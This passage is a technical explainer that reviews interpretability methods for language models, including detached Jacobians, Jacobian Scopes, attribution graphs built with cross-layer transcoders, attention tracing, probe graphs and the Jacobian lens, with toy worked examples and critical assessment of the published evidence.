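Here $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, $y$ is the final activation, and the matrices $J_i^+$ make up the detached Jacobian. Each matrix depends on the entire prompt, so a new prompt needs a new calculation. Detaching changes only the derivatives, not the model's output.

The reconstruction is exact by design, apart from rounding. In Golden's first version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), the relative error was around $10^{-3}$ with 16-bit numbers and $10^{-6}$ with 32-bit numbers. With 64-bit numbers it fell below $10^{-13}$, while the ordinary Jacobian's reconstruction was far from the output. The tests covered several families of open models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, and the largest model was a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama.

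For an eight-token prompt in Llama 3.2 3B, the calculation takes about ten seconds on one GPU. Longer prompts need an approximation that finds only the singular vectors with the largest singular values. Golden used it to find the top 16 for prompts of up to 100 tokens.

### Why an exact reconstruction can mislead

For $y = x \cdot x$ at $x = 3$, holding one factor constant at 3 gives the linear map $y = 3x$, which reproduces the output, 9. But this frozen map has slope 3, while the true derivative is 6, so it gives the wrong change in $y$ for even a tiny change in $x$.

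| | At x = 3 | Slope | Prediction for x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen map | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Tangent (ordinary derivative) | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| True function | 9 | 6 at x = 3 | 16 |

The frozen map also depends on which factor we freeze. Suppose a gated unit computes $pq$ with $p = 2$ and $q = 5$, so its output is 10. Freezing $p$ gives the map $2q$, which assigns all the credit to $q$, and freezing $q$ gives $5p$, which assigns it all to $p$. RelP gives each factor half the credit, which leads to the map $2.5p + q$. All three maps output exactly 10 for these inputs.

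For a single input vector $x$ with output $y$, the matrix $y x^\top / \|x\|^2$ maps $x$ exactly to $y$, and we can compute it without looking inside the model. Exact reconstruction is therefore no evidence about what would happen if the input changed, though it is a good check that the code froze the right terms.

The first version's title described the models as "locally linear", which suggests a map that works for nearby inputs. In the later version, Golden changes this to "pointwise linear" and says that the detached Jacobian would be extremely different a short distance away. He argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are always embeddings of real tokens, never points in between. But we usually want to know what would happen if we swapped one real token for another. If we replaced "spins webs" with "makes honey" in the spider prompt, the map would still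 use the attention weights and gates from the original prompt, so we couldn't use it to predict how the answer would change.

Attribution graphs freeze some of the same nonlinear steps and have a similar limitation.

### What the singular vectors decoded to

Golden's main example is the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". Marin County lies at the northern end of the Golden Gate Bridge. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B predict "Golden", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most", and Qwen 3 predicts "only". Golden decodes a left singular vector by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix and listing the top tokens. He decodes a right singular vector by listing the input tokens whose embeddings are most similar to it.

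In Llama 3.2 3B, the left vectors decoded to possible next words such as "most" and "first". The right vectors decoded to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with words with no clear connection to the prompt. Golden also calculated the detached Jacobian up to each layer. At early layers, it decoded to gibberish. In Llama 3.1 8B, words for bridges appeared next, then local names such as "Oakland" and "SF", and the word "Golden" became prominent later.

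The decoding in Qwen 3 is harder to interpret. The two versions of the paper give the same table, but one attributes it to the 8B model and the other to the 14B. By layer 25 the largest vectors decoded to "bridge" and "exit", and the last layers listed included "span" and "deck". They also included "Kuwait", "Edmonton" and "Tulsa", which Golden reads as places with notable bridges. A few layers earlier, the words included "Saddam" and "Elvis". Nobody listed the expected words beforehand, so almost any place name could count as a success.

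Across 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first input token had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. When one left singular vector dominates like this, the output tends to lie close to it, so finding the predicted word in that vector may be little more than reading the output again. It would be useful to compare these results with the logit lens on the same layers, which takes far less computation.

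The smaller singular vectors may be more informative than the largest. For phrases such as "To see", the largest vector gave common function words like "the" and "a" in both models. For "The broken", Qwen's second vector gave Chinese words for a bicycle, a vase, a necklace and a window, all of which can break. Golden takes this as evidence of a representation shared across languages. He writes that Qwen's smaller vectors contain non-English words in nearly every example, but he puts only 38 of the 100 phrases in this category.

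He also used the matrix to steer models. He computed it at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to a new prompt's embeddings, and mixed the result into that prompt's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Llama 3.1 8B wrote about a trail in the Grand Canyon called the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge".

Golden regards this as validation that the matrix captures meaning, but three examples with no success rate seem too little evidence for that. A simpler explanation is that applying the matrix may amount to ordinary steering with a fixed direction, because a matrix with a stable rank near 1 turns almost any input into a multiple of the same vector.

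### Jacobian Scopes

The largest singular vector shows which change moves the final activation furthest, but that movement may not affect the prediction much. Adding the same amount to every logit, for example, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Jacobian Scopes*, the attribution method by Liu and colleagues, instead uses an output direction $v$ chosen for what it does to the prediction. The score of input token $t$ is

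$$\text{Influence}_t = \|v^\top J_t\|$$

where $J_t$ is the ordinary Jacobian from that token's embedding to the final activation $y$. This is the furthest that $y$ could move along $v$, per unit of change in the embedding, if the change is very small. One backward pass gives the scores for all tokens, so there is no need to compute the whole matrix.

| Version | Direction $v$ | What the score explains |
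|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | The row of the unembedding matrix for a chosen token | That token's logit |
| Fisher Scope | The direction that changes the predicted distribution most | The distribution as a whole |
| Temperature Scope | The direction of $y$ itself | Confidence |

The Fisher direction comes from the matrix

$$F = W_U^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W_U$$

where $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities. For a small change $\delta$ in $y$, the distribution shifts by about $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The Fisher Scope uses the eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue. Using the top 256 eigenvectors improved the results only slightly and took 256 times as many backward passes.

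If "8" and "6" are the only plausible answers to the spider prompt, $F$ has a single nonzero eigenvalue. Its eigenvector is the row for "8" minus the row for "6", up to scale. The Fisher Scope then ranks tokens by their influence on the difference between the logits for "8" and "6", which is the target we would probably have chosen by hand.

The Temperature Scope relies on a longer $y$ giving a sharper prediction. If the logit for "8" is 2 higher than the logit for "6", the probability of "8" is 88%. Doubling the length of $y$ doubles the difference to 4 and raises the probability to 98%. Confidence also depends on the direction of $y$, which is kept fixed in the argument for this version.

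Most of the case studies use one prompt at a time in small Llama 3.2 models. With the Semantic Scope, the prediction that a person was "liberal" was most sensitive to the word "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" was most sensitive to "the South". In a system prompt, "truthful" depended most on "deceive". The scores are lengths, which are never negative, so they can't show whether "Columbia" raised or lowered the logit for "liberal". Replacing "Columbia" with the name of another university would be a more direct test of political bias.

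The Fisher Scope traced "world" in the Dante translation to "mondo", its Italian counterpart. Where the two languages' sentence structures differed, it attributed the influence to several Italian words.

The Temperature Scope gave different patterns for different number series. On a random walk, which has no repeating pattern, most of the influence came from recent numbers. An earlier drop that happened to resemble the latest one also had a peak in influence, so the model may have treated a coincidence as a pattern. The first tokens scored highly too, which Liu and colleagues attributed to *attention sinks*, early tokens that attract attention regardless of their content.

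### What removing tokens can establish

To test the scores, Liu and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next word fell. They did this on 1,000 story passages (LAMBADA) and 1,000 German-to-English translations (IWSLT2017), in six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. More negative numbers in the table mean larger drops.

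| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, stories | Qwen 2.5 3B, stories | Gemma 3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −0.23 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.69 | −1.39 | −1.34 |
| Gradient times input | −1.12 | −1.39 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.16 | −1.34 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.17 | −1.55 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.17 | −1.41 | −1.20 |

All the gradient methods do far better than chance. A Scope significantly beat the best established method in 10 of 12 combinations. The Fisher Scope won six of these and the Temperature Scope won four. One of the other two comparisons was inconclusive. In the other, Gemma 3 4B on translation, integrated gradients won by 0.145, a bigger margin than in nine of the Scopes' ten wins.

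The ranking also depends on what replaces the removed tokens. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with padding tokens, which normally fill unused space, and a Scope came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations. On Gemma 3 4B translations, the Temperature Scope went from the worst gradient method to the best. In Gemma 3 1B, the gradient methods were almost indistinguishable. Both replacements damage the text, which may account for part of the drop.

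A large drop is good evidence that the removed tokens together mattered for the correct word under that replacement. Because the test removes tokens in groups, it doesn't validate each token's score. It also can't show which parts of the model used the tokens.

It also doesn't show why the model preferred one answer over another. Removing "legs" from the spider prompt could lower the probability of "8" as much as removing "webs" does, although only "webs" helps explain why the answer is "8" and not "6". This may partly explain why the Fisher and Temperature Scopes, which don't use the correct word, do so well on a test that measures that word's probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that shift the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on most.

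## Tracing one answer through an attribution graph

Removing tokens from a prompt shows which ones mattered for the answer, but not what the model did with them. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the steps between one prompt and the model's answer. Its nodes include features such as "spider", and its edges show estimates of how much each node contributed to later ones. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method described here on an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

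### Replacing the MLP layers

Single neurons respond to too many unrelated concepts to make good nodes, so the researchers train a *transcoder*, which predicts an MLP layer's output from its input using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs an activation, a transcoder reproduces the layer's computation.

In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

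$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training penalises both prediction errors and the use of many features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on each token.

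Using these predictions in place of the real MLP outputs gives the *replacement model*. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top token matched the original's on half of the test prompts, which were ones the original got right with less than 80% confidence. That is too inaccurate for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers build a *local replacement model* for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and save its attention weights and normalisation divisors.
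2. Hold these fixed in the replacement model.
3. At each layer and position, add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as a constant. These constants are the *error nodes*.

The local replacement model then gives exactly the original output. As with the detached Jacobian, this is true by construction and doesn't show that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

### Computing the edges

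Once attention and normalisation are fixed, each feature affects the inputs of later features linearly. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell\to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation. The decoder vector $W_{\text{dec},s}$ is what the source writes at layer $\ell$, and the encoder vector $W_{\text{enc},t}$ is the direction the target reads. The Jacobian $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ runs from the source's token position $c_s$ to the target's position $c_t$. It treats MLP outputs, attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants, so it covers only what the residual stream carries forward and what attention copies. If the target is a logit, the token's row of the unembedding matrix replaces the encoder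 vector.

Take three nodes from the spider prompt: a "web" feature at "webs", a "spider" feature at "is", and the logit for "8". Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, and one attention head copies vectors from "webs" to "is" with a weight of 0.8. The "web" feature has activation 2 and writes (1, 0.5). The "spider" feature reads (1, 1) and writes (0, 1), and the unembedding row for "8" is (0.5, 1.5).

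| Edge | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| "web" to "spider" | 2 × 0.8 × (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) | 2.4 |
| "spider" to "8" | 2.4 × (0 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.5) | 3.6 |
| "web" to "8" | 2 × 0.8 × (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5) | 2.0 |

The "spider" feature's activation is 2.4, the sum of its incoming edges. The logit is 5.6, of which 3.6 comes through "spider" and 2.0 bypasses it.

The edges don't show the thresholds. If the threshold for "spider" is 1, lowering "web" from 2 to 0.8 cuts the input for "spider" to 0.96, which switches "spider" off. Scaling the edges down in proportion predicts a logit of 2.24, but the actual logit is 0.8.

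### Pruning, grouping and testing

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. They then multiply the edges along each path to the answer and add up the paths. With the rescaled edges in a matrix $A$, this is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

In the spider example, "8" receives 64% of its input from "spider" and 36% directly from "web". The influence of "spider" is 0.64, and the influence of "web" is 1 because both paths start there. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

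Next, the researchers label the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote and their neighbours in the graph. They then group features that do the same job on this prompt into *supernodes*. For example, when the model completes an acronym for a name that includes the word "Digital", three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers group them into one supernode because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt.

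The graph describes the local replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change a supernode's activations in the original model, often to the negative of their normal values, and observe the effect on later features and the output. They keep the attention weights fixed at their original values.

If the graph contains a path from A to B to C, suppressing A will almost certainly reduce B, because the intervention relies on the same linear connection that the edge describes. The useful evidence is the effect on C and on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues say that setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the answer, and that they usually test several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. Their interventions are therefore better evidence that a pathway exists than of how much it normally contributes.

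### A factual case: Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have identified the state first, or it could have used a memorised connection between the two cities.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote saying the name of a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so reasoning through Texas and a direct association can both contribute to the answer.

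Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but barely affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals instead of Austin. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" mostly unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" led Haiku to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

They then made a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features where the "Texas" features had been. On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and turned on the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain it. Similar swaps worked with other places, but places that weren't US states sometimes needed stronger activations.

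### An arithmetic case: 36 + 59

For "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows Haiku computing the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along parallel paths. In one path, the final digits, 6 and 9, activate a feature for that pair, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths use approximate values of the two numbers, and one of these paths leads to a feature for sums near 92. The paths combine to activate a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs "95".

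The features for pairs of digits are necessary because a single step can't detect a sum in general. A feature adds one contribution from each number and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The combined total for these two problems is the same as the combined total for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature must also be active for at least one of those, although neither makes 5.

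The researchers reversed the sign of each supernode in turn:

- Suppressing the feature for a final 6 weakened the whole last-digit path and left the approximate path mostly intact. Haiku confidently answered 98.
- Suppressing the feature for a final 9 changed the answer to 91.
- Suppressing the features for the approximate size of either number weakened the approximate path, but not the last-digit path.
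- Suppressing the feature for the pair 6 and 9 spread the model's predictions over a range of about 5.

These results support the idea that Haiku uses two largely separate paths, although they don't show that we can predict the wrong answer from the graph. The 98 looks as if Haiku added 9 to itself, but by the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92.

The account broadly agrees with the helix model of addition, but some of Haiku's features don't fit that model, such as one that promotes numbers starting with 9.

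### How often it works and how much is missing

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases, they say, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic estimated that understanding one graph takes a few hours, for prompts of only tens of words.

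The error nodes show more precisely how much is missing. On a prompt about patent examiners that ends in "telephone", the 18-layer model's graph had a *completeness score* of 0.80, meaning that error nodes supplied 20% of the inputs to other nodes, with important nodes weighted more heavily. Its *replacement score* was 0.61, meaning that 39% of the influence on the answer originated at error nodes.

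The second number is larger because errors accumulate along a path, and each additional step is another place where an error node can enter. In the spider example, suppose an error node supplied a fifth of the input to "spider". "Spider" supplies 64% of the logit, so 13% of the influence would start at the error node, and the replacement score would be 0.87.

These scores are for a single graph, so graphs for other prompts may score higher or lower. Haiku's graphs may have larger gaps, since the normalised reconstruction error of its best transcoder was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model. Haiku once refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, and nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

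### Explaining where the model attended

An attribution graph built with frozen attention weights shows what information moved between tokens, but not why the model moved it. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph shows only that the answer came from the earlier "Sally". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, it likewise traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, without showing how Haiku selected the option with the correct year, 1945.

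Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention. A head's attention score depends on the activations at the position it attends from and the position it attends to. If these activations are sums of features, with strengths $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $v_i$ and $u_j$, the score splits into one term per pair:

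$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, v_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j$$

$W_{QK}$ is a matrix specific to the head, and the formula leaves out constants and reconstruction errors. If the feature strengths are 2 and 3 and the matrix term is 0.5, that pair adds 3 to the score. The researchers also split each edge by attention head, so they know which heads' scores to examine.

In the Aunt Sally prompt, some heads moved information about "Aunt" to the name that followed it. Later heads at the second "Aunt" attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature of "Sally" from the attention scores of these later heads, Haiku predicted generic names for aunts.

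This effect required editing 3–10% of all heads. When the attention of the other heads was frozen, editing fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that the other heads normally compensate for the edits.

For the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to options based on "correct answer" features that Haiku had computed earlier. The researchers tested this by suppressing these features on the right option and adding them to a wrong one, and they report that the results supported the mechanism.

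This method still doesn't fully explain an attention weight, because the softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores of all the others. "Sally" might get the largest weight because its own score is high or because something lowered the scores of other names. A researcher has to look through the list of terms to find out which.

Another approach is to change the model. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proposal to train a finished model further so that its attention becomes sparse. That should leave fewer connections to explain, but the explanation would apply to the retrained model rather than the original.

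### When the replacement takes a different route

A transcoder is trained to match the outputs of the MLP layers, but it may do so by a different mechanism. For example, the 18-layer model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". In the graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer, "Copenhagen" features activate a "Denmark" feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapses these repeated steps into features at layer 1. Its graph is easier to read, with an average path length of 2.3 instead of 3.7, but it is inaccurate if the original model uses the longer chain.

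Ameisen and colleagues measured the problem by making the same change in the original model and the local replacement model and comparing their responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with each further layer. Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs better, but matched the original model's responses slightly worse in direction and much worse in size. Adding features therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem.

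The graphs were more reliable over short distances. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model.

The graphs that Kamath and colleagues used to study attention also avoid some of this problem. The researchers identify the features at each layer with sparse autoencoders and take derivatives through the original model's MLPs, so there is no substitute MLP that could compute the output differently. However, the MLPs are nonlinear, so the edges are only local estimates, with the same weakness as attribution patching. The researchers also tried replacing the attention layers with *multi-token transcoders*, whose features can span several positions, but this left more of the computation in error nodes.

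### What depends on the analyst

The analyst decides how much of the graph to keep. For an acronym prompt that ends in "SG", the cutoff makes a large difference:

| Share of influence kept when pruning | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The scores count removed nodes as errors. The default graph is less than a quarter of the size of the largest one, but explains noticeably less.

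Grouping features into supernodes requires more judgement. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A supernode called "say during" would contain different features on different prompts, which makes it hard to test whether a mechanism is general. Labels can also be wrong. The researchers thought that the feature for the pair 6 and 9 detected any sum ending in 5 until they examined the arithmetic features on all two-digit sums.

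The graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. In Haiku, recognising a familiar name switches off "can't answer" features. To find these features, the researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

As a safeguard, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before running the interventions. Open-source tools also let other people check the choices. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced *circuit-tracer*, a library for making attribution graphs of open models, and an interactive website hosted by Neuronpedia. Users can also use the library to set features to chosen values and see how the output changes.

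Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since collaborated on replications and extensions, according to Neuronpedia. Goodfire trained its own cross-layer transcoders for one of these projects, which takes far more computing power than making a graph with existing transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training takes about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for a 2-billion-parameter model and 3,844 hours for a 9-billion-parameter model.

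### Tracing a concept instead of a token

All of these graphs explain why the model produced a token, but a model can represent a concept without writing it. For example, it might recognise an insult in a quotation and continue with a neutral word. In August 2026, Palit and colleagues published a way to trace such concepts. They train a linear probe for the concept, with direction $\theta$, and use its score, $\theta^\top x_\ell$, as the graph's target instead of a logit. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

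They built a probe graph and a token graph for each prompt and removed three sets of features: those only in the probe graph, those only in the token graph, and those in both. The table gives the probe score after removal, followed by the share of prompts on which the model's top token changed.

| Removed features | Gemma 2 2B, toxicity | Gemma 2 2B, truthfulness | Llama 3.2 1B, toxicity | Llama 3.2 1B, truthfulness |
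|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 41.9 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Probe graph only | 41.3, 0% | 29.8, 25% | −0.10, 0% | 0.11, 0% |
| Token graph only | 101.8, 100% | 41.8, 100% | 0.43, 100% | 0.09, 100% |
| Both graphs | 36.5, 38% | 2.9, 67% | 0.67, 78% | 0.08, 17% |

For toxicity, removing the probe-only features greatly lowered the score without changing the next token in either model. The unchanged token is more informative than the lower score, which is not very surprising because the method selects these features for their contribution to the score.

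Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing an answer rely on separate circuits, but the last row doesn't fit that conclusion well. In Gemma, removing the shared features lowered both scores more than removing the probe-only features did, and often changed the token too. For truthfulness in Llama, removing the probe-only features had almost no effect. A more cautious conclusion is that some features contribute to the probe's score without affecting the next token.

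The shape of the graph also helped predict how accurate a probe would be. Across four concepts and all layers of Gemma, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.91 with actual accuracy, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer. Accurate probes tended to have graphs in which a few nodes accounted for most of the influence. The pattern was weaker in Llama.

The most useful application may be checking what a probe responds to. The toxicity data paired similar contexts to keep the probe from relying on keywords, but much of the probe's score came from two features in the first layer, one for words that insult someone's intelligence and one for swear words and slurs. The most informative feature for sentiment was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it probably detected the type of text rather than its sentiment. For a probe meant to distinguish reasoning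 from recall, one feature appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and no recall prompts. It was active on comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it seems to detect how a question is worded rather than whether the model reasons about it.

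## Building a Jacobian lens from many prompts

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the same matrix for every prompt at a given layer, so it is not a per-example method. Researchers apply the matrix to any activation from that layer to get a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the lens in July 2026 and used it to read "spider" from Claude's middle layers on the spider prompt. They had built the matrices from a thousand unrelated texts, so the word shows what such an activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later in the text. Only an intervention can establish whether Claude used the concept for this particular answer.

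The main advantage of a Jacobian lens is speed. An attribution graph takes hours to analyse and covers one prompt, but after fitting a lens to a model, a researcher can read an activation with a single matrix multiplication.

### Fitting the matrix

Where the logit lens ignores the later layers, the J-lens first applies an estimate of what they do on average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompts},\; t,\; t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

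1. Take 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text that resembles the model's training data.
2. Run the model on each sequence. For every position $t$, calculate how a small change in the activation at layer $\ell$ would change the final activation at $t$ and at each later position.
3. Average these Jacobians over positions and sequences.
4. To read a new activation, multiply it by $J_\ell$, apply the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

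Because of the later positions in step 2, the lens can pick up a concept that the model won't mention for several more words.

Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, and two contexts give these Jacobians:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{so} \quad J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.5 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The unembedding row for "spider" is (1, 0) and the row for "8" is (0, 1). For the activation (0.5, 2), the logit lens gives "8" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 0.5. The J-lens turns the activation into (3, 1), so "spider" ranks highest. In this toy model, the middle layer stores "spider" in the second entry and later layers move it to the first, which the logit lens does not account for.

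Fitting the lens takes the most computation because every sequence needs a full Jacobian. Each Jacobian requires one backward pass per row, although researchers can run these in batches. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, gives a fitting time of about 11 hours for Qwen3.5-0.8B with 100 prompts on a laptop.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that the published code differs slightly from the formula. The code sums over the later positions instead of averaging. If every pair of positions counts equally, this only multiplies the matrix by a constant, which the normalisation removes. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each sequence because they act as attention sinks.

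### J-lens vectors and the J-space

Multiplying a token's unembedding row by $J_\ell$ gives a direction at layer $\ell$, the token's J-lens vector:

$$v_{\ell,c}^\top = W_U[c,:]\,J_\ell$$

In the toy model, the vector for "spider" is (0, 1.5) and the vector for "8" is (2, 0). Their dot products with the activation (0.5, 2) are 3 and 1, the same scores as before. Researchers can also use these vectors to steer the model, swap one concept for another, or label a direction that another method found. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) labels a direction by listing the tokens whose J-lens vectors have the highest and lowest dot products with it.

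Ranked lists tend to contain near-duplicates because J-lens vectors overlap. If "spider" has the vector (1, 0) and "insect" has (0.8, 0.6), the activation (2, 0) scores 2 for "spider" and 1.6 for "insect", although twice the "spider" vector accounts for all of it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also approximate an activation as a weighted sum of J-lens vectors:

$$h_\ell \approx \sum_c \alpha_c\, v_{\ell,c}, \qquad \alpha_c \ge 0$$

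*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) limits each weighted sum of vectors to at most 25 weights above zero. Without this limit, a sum could match almost any activation, because a vocabulary usually has many more tokens than an activation has entries. A greedy algorithm, gradient pursuit, picks the vectors one at a time and adjusts the weights as it goes. The J-space is the set of activations that sums within the limit can produce.

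Most of an activation lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in Claude's activations.

### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The tuned lens, from 2023, also applies a fitted map at each layer, trained to reproduce the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this makes it correlational, since the map can use anything in the activation that predicts the output. On a prompt with a hidden step, it therefore tends to show the answer instead of the step. Training on texts like the spider prompt would reward the map for outputting "8" as soon as "8" was predictable, but not for outputting "spider".

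Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. Most of the examples below come from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, a later post that used five similar sets. The arithmetic example is only an illustration.

| Prompt set | Example | Concept to find |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step facts | "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" | Mars |
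| Other languages | "lo opuesto de 'grande' es" (the opposite of "big" is) | small |
| Association | Someone can't buy groceries without strangers taking photos | fame |
| Typos | "our favorite resturant" | restaurant |
| Poetry | A line ending in "fog", before the rhyming line | dog |
| Order of operations | (2 + 5) × 3 = | 7 |

The J-lens found the concepts more often than either of the other lenses, even when it was fitted on only 10 prompts. Ten unrelated texts are too few for the lens's matrix to encode that Mars is the fourth planet, so that fact probably came from the model. A flexible probe might have derived it itself.

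The J-lens predicts the next token poorly, so it doesn't improve on the logit lens for every purpose. Either of the other two lenses is better for finding when the model's prediction settles on "8".

These tests also don't penalise irrelevant words. They count a success when the expected concept ranks highly, but in ordinary use nobody knows which concept to expect. An eleven-token prompt in a 60-layer model produces 660 lists, one for each token at each layer, and the top ten words of each make 6,600 entries. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, recommends the lens for generating hypotheses and warns of many false positives.

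### Results on open models

Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* demonstrates the spider example on an open Qwen model, which answers the question correctly without writing out any reasoning. Visitors can look at the lens output.

*JLence* reimplements the J-lens, and its developer tested it on two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The word "Paris" entered the J-lens's top 100 words 12 to 26 layers earlier than it entered the logit lens's. This result agrees in direction with that of Gurnee and colleagues, but it covers only one concept, and a researcher who reads only the top ten words might miss both entries.

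*J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the next token in all 11 layers tested. Refitting it on 150 sequences changed little. Gurnee and colleagues found the same weakness in next-token prediction, so this doesn't contradict their original results. A test on intermediate concepts would be more informative, although GPT-2 may be too weak to solve many two-step problems.

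Anyone can now repeat such tests without fitting their own lens. *jspace lenses* provides lenses for five open models, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* covers eight.

### What averaging removes

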